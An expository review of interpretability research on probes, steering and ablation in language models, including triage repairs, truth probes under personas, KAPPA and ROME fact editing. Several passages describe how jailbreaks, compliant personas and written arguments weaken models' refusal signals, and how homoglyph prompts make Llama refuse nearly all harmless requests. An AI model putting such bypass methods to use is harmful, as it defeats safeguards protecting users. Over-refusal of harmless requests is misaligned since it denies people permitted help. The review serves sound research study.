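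### Two results that failed a random-direction control

Reblitz-Richardson also ran the reply inversion task. In the first run, adding the harm direction reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, which seemed to replicate the earlier finding. In a second run, with random directions of matched size as a control, the harm direction reversed none of the answers and pushed them towards "safe". The causal claim now depends on a model outside the panel's four, Qwen 2.5 14B, in which the harm direction reversed 33% of answers.

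This shows that such an effect can disappear under a stricter test, even in a closely related model. It doesn't overturn the original result, which came from Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. A result from steering at a single strength, with no random directions for comparison, is weak evidence that the model uses a concept.

The other failure involved GPT-OSS, which reasons in writing before it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all 7 requests tested. Arguments that harmful requests were harmless made it comply with 6 of 10 that it had been refusing, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat. The hidden state also moved along the refusal direction as the arguments grew stronger, but it moved even further along about one in five random directions, so this movement may not explain how the arguments worked.

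Those random directions were a stricter comparison than usual because they followed the way the models' hidden states vary. Just before the models answer, their hidden states vary mainly along roughly 8 to 15 dimensions out of thousands. A direction drawn evenly from the whole space would mostly miss these dimensions, so the arguments would barely move the hidden states along it, and the refusal direction would have looked special by comparison. The changes in behaviour are real, though based on few requests. The movement along the refusal direction doesn't explain them.

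The controls sometimes confirm an effect too. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing matched random directions left it at about 0.75. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy by only 0.02. This difference between the models fits the swap tests, in which refusal and moral judgement had much more in common in Llama than in OLMo.

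### Truth probes under a persona

Truth probes are a clear case of a readout that follows a model's answers but does little to produce them. Models often say false things when they play a character. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares falsehoods that a historical character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a difference between them reflects the persona rather than the truth.

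In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 3–6% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 true without the persona, and 41–89% with it. The persona also moved the truth probes' readings towards "true". On their own, these results could suggest that the persona changes what the model represents as true, and that this changes the answer.

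Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of "true" answers from 5% to 65%, removing 13% of that effect would lower the share only to about 57%. Another truth probe read the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and when Ghosh used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

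The most likely explanation is that the persona affects the probe's reading and the model's answer through largely separate mechanisms. Other researchers had made models treat false statements as true by intervening on truth directions, so these directions can influence answers. Under a persona, however, the answer apparently depends mostly on something else. Adjusting the truth directions is therefore less likely to correct such answers, and a lie detector built on a truth probe could output "true" while the model gives a false answer in character.

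Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh also tested only linear probes, and the removal may have missed part of the concept. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. If the same applies to truth, directions found in the ordinary assistant would not fully cover those that matter when the model plays a scholar.

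### Why removal tests can mislead

If removing a direction at one place leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model can produce that behaviour without the direction there. The model may still use the concept, because a backup may have taken over. For example, a triage model might mark a message as urgent if either of two components signals danger. In an emergency both do, so removing either one leaves the reply unchanged. Testing each removal separately would suggest that neither component matters, although the model needs at least one of them to mark the message as urgent.

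A later layer can also restore what researchers removed, for instance by copying information about danger from another token. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* lists this self-repair among its limitations. Researchers can look for it by running a probe on later layers after the removal. If the probe still detects danger, the information has returned or was never fully removed, and they have to remove it in more places at once.

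Even without a backup, a model may spread a signal so widely that removing one part has little effect. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to the attention heads that contribute to it. The top head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward steps also contributed.

Removal can also miss a concept that the model encodes non-linearly. Suppose a dose of medicine is dangerous when it doesn't suit the patient. The first number in an imaginary hidden state is 1 for an adult and −1 for a child, and the second is 1 for an adult's dose and −1 for a child's dose.

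| Patient and dose | Hidden state | Product of the two numbers | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, adult's dose | (1, 1) | 1 | No |
| Child, child's dose | (−1, −1) | 1 | No |
| Adult, child's dose | (1, −1) | −1 | Yes |
| Child, adult's dose | (−1, 1) | −1 | Yes |

The safe cases and the dangerous ones both average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. No weighted sum of the two numbers ranks the dangerous cases above the safe ones better than chance. LEACE, a widely used erasure method (Belrose et al., 2023), guarantees that no linear classifier can recover a concept from the altered hidden states. That already holds here, so LEACE would change nothing. A later feed-forward step could still combine the two numbers and identify every dangerous dose. Linear erasure therefore doesn't show that a concept is gone, and behaviour that survives it may still depend on the concept.

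Removing a direction can also make it look as if the model uses it when it doesn't. If urgent messages score 12 along the direction and routine ones score 10, removal sets every score to 0, far outside the normal range. The replies may change only because later layers have never received such hidden states. Setting the score to the average, 11, disturbs the hidden state less, and replacing an urgent message's 12 with a routine message's 10 is better still. If the reply changes only when the score is 0, the model probably doesn't use the difference between 12 and 10 to recognise emergencies.

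### Absent or unused

These tests help to determine whether a triage model that misses an emergency fails to represent the danger or represents it without using it. This affects the choice of repair, because teaching the model more medical facts may achieve little if it already represents the danger, and work on how that representation affects the output can't help if the model doesn't have one.

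To tell which it is, a developer has to look at the failures themselves, because a high score over all cases could come from the emergencies that the model already catches. In the triage study, the probe's AUROC of 0.98 covered all 144 hazardous cases, of which the model caught 65 and missed 79. Even if the probe ranked every caught case above every benign one, its AUROC on the missed cases alone would have to be

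(0.98 × 144 − 65) / 79 ≈ 0.96

So the missed cases must have been almost as easy to read as the rest. This favours "present but unused", as long as the probe reads danger and not who wrote the message. A swap test could then narrow the diagnosis:

| What researchers find in the missed cases | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Neither linear nor non-linear readouts detect danger | The concept is absent | Better training data, follow-up questions to the patient |
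| Readouts detect danger, and swapping in the score from a caught case corrects the reply | The model uses the concept, but the signal is too weak | Strengthen the signal |
| Readouts detect danger, but no swap or removal of the concept changes the reply | The concept is probably unused | Train a link to the reply, or use the readout as an alarm |
| Readouts detect danger, and removing some other direction corrects the reply | Something else suppresses the response | Deal with whatever suppresses it |

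Suppression does seem to occur. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering a model towards a compliant persona suppressed its refusals in the late layers. Restoring the refusal signal in those layers, or removing the persona's influence there, brought refusals back, so a model suppressed in this way doesn't need to learn more about which requests are harmful.

The same seems to be true of some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal, while the hidden states at the end of the instruction still grouped with those of harmful requests. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. They therefore built Latent Guard, a detector that reads the harmfulness signal directly, whether or not the model refuses. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was 75% accurate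 with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) instead tries to repair the link between harmfulness and refusal by fine-tuning the model.

Sometimes the available evidence doesn't show why a model fails. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced letters in prompts with similar-looking characters from other alphabets and added a template announcing that the text was encoded. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on similar topics. With these changes, it refused 99% of both. It may no longer have recognised which requests were harmful, or it may have recognised them and refused everything anyway. Zhang and colleagues leave this open. They had tried to explain the result with probes but withdrew that explanation. One of the errors they report is that they fitted and tested a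 probe on the same prompts, so it recognised individual prompts rather than the property they wanted to read.

In one control, which put ordinary, readable text inside the same template, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests. This suggests that much of Llama's problem lies in how it uses the information. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 12% of harmless requests in the template with ordinary text, but 33% once the characters changed. Converting the characters back to normal letters before the model reads them would therefore undo most of the damage in Qwen, whichever diagnosis is correct, but much less of it in Llama.

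## Correcting outputs by changing hidden states

If a triage model represents danger but doesn't act on it, the obvious repair is to strengthen the signal by steering, which changes the hidden state h to h′ = h + αv. Steering only has to change the reply in a causal test, but as a repair it has to correct wrong replies without changing right ones, on messages that nobody has labelled yet. It requires choosing the direction v, the layer and tokens at which to add it, and the strength α. If v has length 1, the effect of α depends on the length of h. For example, adding 10v to a hidden state of length 200 shifts it by 5% of its length.

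### Four attempts to repair a triage model

In their triage study, Basu and colleagues tested whether such repairs work. Qwen 2.5 7B had caught only 65 of the 144 hazards, although a probe could detect danger in its hidden states almost perfectly. The researchers tried four methods and counted how many missed hazards each one corrected and how many correct detections it lost.

The first method used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. For every message, the researchers overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard. The setting they report as best switched these concepts off, even though the aim was to make the model notice the hazard, and switching off random concepts corrected more misses. The named concepts seem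 to have had little influence on the replies. Of all activations, 99.92% were below 0.01, and the chosen concepts averaged 0.053 for hazards the model caught and 0.051 for those it missed.

The other three methods used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average level in the caught cases.

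Another study first used a lens to track words such as "911" and "ambulance" across the model's layers. Unsurprisingly, these words never came near the top of the model's predictions, even for hazards it caught, because the researchers applied the lens at the position just before the reply, and few replies begin with such words. They then picked layer 22, where caught and missed hazards differed most on this measure, and steered along the difference in means between the two groups.

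The last method steered along the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
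| Qwen, steering at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

At best, changing hidden states increases the number of hazards caught from 65 (45%) to 80 (56%). Basu and colleagues conclude that even when a model's hidden states represent hazards almost perfectly, changing those states doesn't reliably correct its outputs. They suspect this is a fundamental limit of steering.

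The experiment is less conclusive than that. The two steering methods are almost the same method applied in neighbouring layers, and at α = 5 their net gains were similar (11 and 10 cases). At layer 23, the gain rose from 0 to 10 to 15 as steering strength increased, and it was still rising at the highest strength tested. Stronger steering might have corrected more cases, or it might have started to garble the replies.

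The autoencoder result is also suspicious because not one outcome changed, even with random features. The method passes every hidden state through an imperfect reconstruction, which should alter at least a few replies. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. Another possible explanation is that the edit barely changed the hidden states, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether the features matter. The autoencoder itself was weak. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, and 1,455 features were active at a time, compared with about 408 in Tyagi and Heimersheim's autoencoder of the same size.

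Other weaknesses may make the steering look better than it is. The researchers computed the direction from the same 65 caught and 79 missed hazards on which they tested it. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10. The counts of corrections and losses cover only the hazardous messages. Steering towards urgent replies could also raise false alarms on the 256 benign ones, and without that number nobody can tell whether a clinic would be better off.

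### How large was the gap?

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output. They subtract the share of hazards the model's output caught (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%), but AUROC doesn't measure the share of hazards caught. The probe's accuracy of 96.25% allows a better comparison. It means 15 errors in 400 messages, so even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe would have caught 129 of 144, or 90%.

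The 45% is probably too low, because the researchers searched replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed those addressed to the care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share to 73%, so the gap could be as small as 17 points. Some of the remaining misses may not be failures. Of the 144 hazards, 21 concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem could easily contain no urgent phrase.

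Basu and colleagues argue that the phrase search doesn't bias their estimates of the repairs, because they applied it equally before and after steering. But they also used the search to build the steering direction. If about half of the "missed" hazards had received an urgent reply in different words, the direction partly reflects a difference in how advice is phrased, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

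The probe's score of 0.98 may also overstate how well the hidden states represent danger. The score was already 0.96 after the first of 28 layers, when the hidden states still represent little more than the words themselves, so vocabulary alone may separate most of the cases. A rule based only on whether the physician or a real patient wrote each message would score about 0.83. Testing the two sets of messages separately would show how much of the 0.98 reflects danger. Until someone runs that test, the study is good evidence that these particular edits repaired little, but weaker evidence that the hidden states represented the hazards the model missed.

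### Why a good readout can be a poor lever

Detection and correction can come apart even when the readout is perfect. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers,

x₁ = s + 8n and x₂ = n

where s is urgency (1 or −1) and n is tone (0 for neutral, −0.5 for calm). Later layers look only at x₁ and produce an urgent reply if it is above zero. The combination x₁ − 8x₂ equals s exactly, so the perfect readout lies along (1, −8). A change in urgency, however, moves the hidden state along (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 1/√65, or 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of 83°. In the earlier example, where tone had a weaker influence, the angle was only 45°.

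If we steer by 4 along the readout direction, x₁ rises by only about 0.5, and most of the push goes into x₂, which later layers ignore. Steering by 4 along (1, 0) is much more effective, but it causes a new problem:

| Message | x₁ before | Readout | x₁ after adding 4 | x₁ after copying the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, neutral | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Urgent, calm | −3 (missed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
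| Routine, neutral | −1 | −1 | 3 (false alarm) | −1 |
| Routine, calm | −5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The fixed push corrects the reply to the calm emergency but causes a false alarm on a routine message, because it raises every message by the same amount. The method in the last column measures urgency along (1, −8) and adds the result along (1, 0), and all four replies are correct.

Similar results have been found in real models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe to predict how errors spread through a model's chain of thought. Across 11,556 generations, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. Steering strongly along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases of one type.

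The same distinction matters when researchers choose features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth direction reversed a model's answers on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features most aligned with that direction reversed 6.8%, while removing 16 chosen for both alignment and strong influence on the output reversed 12.1%. Basu and colleagues chose their 20 features only for their association with hazards, so those features may have had little influence on the output.

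### What an angle of 83° means

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* compares two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B to look for this gap. One is the model's habit of always wrapping JSON data in code markers when asked for it. The researchers took the model's output vector for an opening brace, subtracted the one for the code marker, and added the resulting direction in the late layers. This direction removed the markers from every reply, while 100 random directions had no effect. It also detected whether a reply would contain the markers.

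The other behaviour is making things up. If someone asks for the capital of Norlandia, a place that doesn't exist, the model usually invents one. From layer 5 on, a probe perfectly separated invented places, people and substances from real ones. But steering along the difference in means made the model refuse less and invent more. A direction that favours refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with one detection direction and −0.06 with the difference in means.

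It's tempting to treat 0.12 as a measurement of the distance between knowing and acting, especially as it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and hardly changed with instruction tuning. But it may mostly reflect how the researchers built the directions. Each one averages the output vectors of a few words and subtracts the average for a few others:

| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
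|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs. If the words' vectors were otherwise unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The researchers used the same word lists for every model, so agreement between models doesn't rule this out. The −0.06 doesn't have this problem, but unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

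The researchers found that the angle doesn't predict how well steering works. When they measured it with independently built directions, it was close to 90° for the formatting habit too, although that habit is easy to steer. Llama 3.2 1B has nearly the same angle as Gemma for invented entities and refuses all of them without any steering. It was more useful to ask whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction detected its behaviour almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Finding this out requires testing the direction on the model's behaviour, because the angle doesn't show it.

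They also tried a compromise, rotating the detection direction by an angle θ towards refusal:

v(θ) = cos θ · d + sin θ · r

Here d is the detection direction and r is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. With θ = 15° and α = 15, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. This is quite a good repair, and the test questions were new.

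The improvement may not come from the rotation, though. In the trial used to select the angle, which had only 20 invented entities per setting, every angle from 0° to 90° gave 80–90% refusals, compared with 60% without steering. The test on new questions compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so the unrotated direction might have worked just as well. The unrotated direction promotes openings such as "Unfortunately", so it probably has some effect.

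### Letting the readout choose the correction

A fixed push has to suit every input. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, instead compute a separate correction for each question, much as in the last column of the example above. Their method, KAPPA, uses two probes on the same hidden state. A knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and a prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. KAPPA then makes the smallest change that gives the prediction probe the knowledge probe's scores:

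h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

W has one column of prediction-probe weights for each option, and p and k are the two probes' scores. If the probes agree, the hidden state doesn't change. If the knowledge probe scores B highest but the model is about to choose A, the edit raises B and lowers A in the part of the hidden state that predicts the choice.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the best of three settings for KAPPA. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and GSM8k consists of school maths problems.

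| Benchmark and model | Unaltered | Fixed steering vector | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ-Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBQ-Age, Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| GSM8k, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

These results are much better than those in the triage study, and on Llama the tailored correction clearly beats a fixed vector. On Qwen, the model used for triage, KAPPA closes only about a quarter of the gap on TruthfulQA.

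Part of the gain may come from the probe's training labels rather than from knowledge the model has but doesn't use. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer. Llama chose it 13–27% of the time, and the knowledge probe 38–51%. A probe can learn from a few hundred labelled examples that "undetermined" is often right, without finding any hidden judgement about each question. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, where favouring a common answer helps less, the probe was hardly better than the model. The limited transfer between datasets also suggests that the labels contribute, although probes from TruthfulQA improved agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points.

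The probe alone usually scores higher than the model does after its hidden state is edited, so for a multiple-choice question a developer could use the probe's answer. Editing is useful only if it also improves replies in ordinary prose, which a probe can't write. Park and colleagues tested this on Qwen with probes trained on multiple-choice questions. Correct answers rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, stayed about the same on BBQ-Age, and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8k. These small changes are more relevant to a triage model than the multiple-choice results, because a triage model writes to people.

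### When the readout is wrong and when the lever is weak

A correction based on a readout can fail because the readout is wrong or because the edit doesn't control the answer. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) separates these causes with an artificial memory task. Each prompt assigns six tasks to six entities, continues with 256 tokens of code-like filler, and ends with a request for one entity's task. The assignments are random, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

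When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the hidden state from the average for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. The push was half as long as the hidden state. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 28.0. Random pushes of the same size corrected few failures.

The edit also made some correct answers wrong, with 64% to 97% staying correct depending on the model. When the researchers pushed the hidden state towards the true answer, which they wouldn't have in real use, every correct answer stayed correct, so the losses came from the probe's mistakes. But even pushing towards the true answer corrected only 18% of failures in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. A better probe would have helped very little in that model, because the hidden state at the chosen layer had little effect on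 the answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, repeated the test on versions of one small model, Pythia 1.4B, saved at different stages of its training:

| Training step | Failures | Corrected by pushing towards the true answer | Corrected by pushing towards the probe's answer | Corrected by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
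| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, none of the changes to hidden states worked. By step 8,000, pushing the hidden state in the right direction usually corrected the answer, but the probe seldom identified that direction. Following the probe lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% because it corrected fewer answers than it made wrong. At the end of training, the same procedure raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The most likely explanation is that the probe became much more accurate, though Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they can't fully separate this from changes in how the model responds to a push using only their totals.

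Ravulapalli and colleagues contrast their result with the triage study, presenting theirs as a setting where a probe can guide repairs. But they didn't rerun the triage task, and the two studies differ in almost every respect. The answer in their memory task is one word from a short list and appears in the prompt. In triage, the model has to judge what a message implies and then write several sentences. Their success shows that a probe can sometimes guide a repair, which makes a general limit on steering unlikely, but it doesn't show how often this will work on harder judgements.

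### The answer may already be in the output scores

A wrong reply with a correct probe seems to show that information got lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample that shows why this doesn't follow. Put in terms of triage, a model might score its two possible replies like this:

| Message | Score for "routine" | Score for "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 | −2 |
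| Urgent | 0 | −1 |

The model always picks "routine" and misses every emergency, even though a probe on its hidden states might be right every time. The model's output score for "urgent" still identifies every emergency, and adding 1.5 to it corrects all the replies. A developer could make this correction without finding a direction in the hidden states or changing them.

The researchers checked for this in the fully trained Pythia model by training one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the scores of the possible answers, then comparing them on questions the model got wrong. They found no clear difference, but with only 20 training examples for each possible answer, the test could easily have missed a modest one. Still, adjusting the scores takes so little compute that any repair to hidden states ought to beat it, and Basu and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

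### Calling a tool and playing a game

Agents make many decisions that resemble triage, such as whether to use a calculator for arithmetic. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as necessary if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four open models made the wrong choice on 27–54% of arithmetic problems, sometimes by calling a tool they didn't need. Probes could often detect both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular just before the reply, including in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. As with Gemma, the angle alone doesn't explain the errors.

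The researchers then steered two of the models along the direction for the decision, which reversed 66–100% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and task. This was not yet a repair, because they already knew the right choice in each case and steered toward it. To repair the choices, they used the probe for necessity and left the hidden states unchanged. If the probe indicated that a tool was needed, they forced the model to call it, and otherwise they blocked the call. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3 8B's wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 37.8% to 14.8%. The improvements on TruthfulQA were smaller.

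Never calling the calculator would have achieved much of the gain on Qwen. Qwen needed it for only about 14% of the arithmetic problems, so that rule would have reduced the wrong choices to about 14%. On Llama, the same rule would have been wrong about 41% of the time, so the probe made a real difference there.

In games, the problem seems to be that models don't fully use the information in their hidden states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play repeated two-move games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, such as choosing the first move 70% of the time. A probe estimated that strategy from the hidden states. Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

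Steering along the probe's weights had only a modest effect. It brought the models' play closer to how they would play against the target strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. One model's result in poker was near chance. Steering in a word game also performed near chance, but the researchers had no trained probe to supply the direction there.

The 95% doesn't show that the models held a good strategy and ignored it. A simple predictor that saw only the list of past moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, since the task is mostly counting. Finding the best reply then takes a short calculation with the payoffs, which the researchers did for the model. When they wrote the probe's estimates into the prompt, play changed much more than it did without them, but the payoffs didn't consistently improve. If a model can't make good use of a belief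 stated in its prompt, strengthening the same belief in its hidden states probably won't help much, and the model may need help with the calculation instead.

### Correcting named concepts

Concept-based models are supposed to avoid the search for a direction. Developers train them to predict concepts that people can name, such as "red wing", and to base their final answer on those concepts. A person who sees a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and expect a better answer. Steerling is a language model of this general kind.

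Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that changing a concept to its true value can make a model's answer worse. A model's named concepts rarely cover everything that matters, so many models also have an unnamed channel for the rest. Suppose a model estimates severity by adding its value for "chest pain" to a value from the unnamed channel. It tends to underestimate chest pain, giving 0.2 when the truth is 1, and has learned to add 0.8 through the unnamed channel, which gives the correct total of 1. If a doctor changes chest pain to 1, the total becomes 1.8 because the unnamed channel still adds 0.8.

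The researchers proved that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model almost exactly meets two conditions that earlier work proposed as safeguards. They then measured the harm in models that identify bird species from photographs, using 50 named concepts at a time. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and checked whether the average error ever rose above its starting level.

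One group of models was trained to do well once all 50 concepts were correct. These models did improve by the end, but in 91.2% of the correction orders they did worse at some stage than with no correction. An extra training penalty for harmful steps reduced this to 51.4% and made the worst stages much less harmful. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%.

The increases in error were mostly small, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a language model. But in practice, corrections are usually partial. A doctor reviewing a triage decision might fix two or three concepts and leave thousands unchecked, and the model may have learned to rely on the errors the doctor removes.

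## Editing weights at the place where a concept was located

Anyone who steers a model has to do it on every message, because the model computes new hidden states each time. The weights, the numbers it uses in this computation, stay the same between messages, so a developer can edit them once and repair the model for everyone who runs the new version. But Qwen 2.5 7B has more than seven billion weights, so the developer has to choose which ones to change. The obvious approach seems to be to find where the model stores the relevant concept and edit the weights there. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on simple facts, because it is easy to check whether a model now answers "Paris" instead of "Seattle".

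### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every hidden state.
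2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. Later layers continue from there as usual.

The effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where the information matters.

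Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt.

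### Writing a new fact into a layer

They tested this conclusion with an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. A feed-forward step turns a token's hidden state into a vector k and then multiplies k by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key for "Space Needle" over 50 short random contexts, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" likely but hardly changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

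Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that records which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The edited matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction at the end is 1 for the Space Needle and should be close to 0 for everything else. If another landmark has a similar key, it also receives part of the correction. Suppose each key has only two numbers, C treats all keys alike, and the layer outputs one number, which favours Paris if positive and Seattle if negative. Before the edit, W is (−2, −2).

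| Landmark | Key | Output before | After an edit that aims for 2 | After an edit that aims for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, 0.8) | −2.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

After the stronger edit, the model places the market in Paris too, so even an edit to a single fact can fail to preserve what already worked.

On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time, so correcting the answer is easy. But on a harder set of invented facts, Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts and did not affect the model's answers about other subjects, while each competing method failed at one or the other.

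### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME from averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) looked individually at 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many of these, causal tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. If the location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work less well on those facts.

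For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues compared two numbers:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Both measures have a maximum value of 1. The first measures how much of the true answer's probability returns when the researchers restore the hidden states around that layer. The second compares the probability of the new, false answer before and after an edit at that layer.

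At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's poor results, which left little for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for measures other than the rewrite score, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged. It held with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with different numbers of restored layers, and with a method that locates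 facts by setting hidden states to zero.

Hase and colleagues then tried to bring editing closer to what tracing measures. They defined five editing problems, shown here for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Problem | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely |
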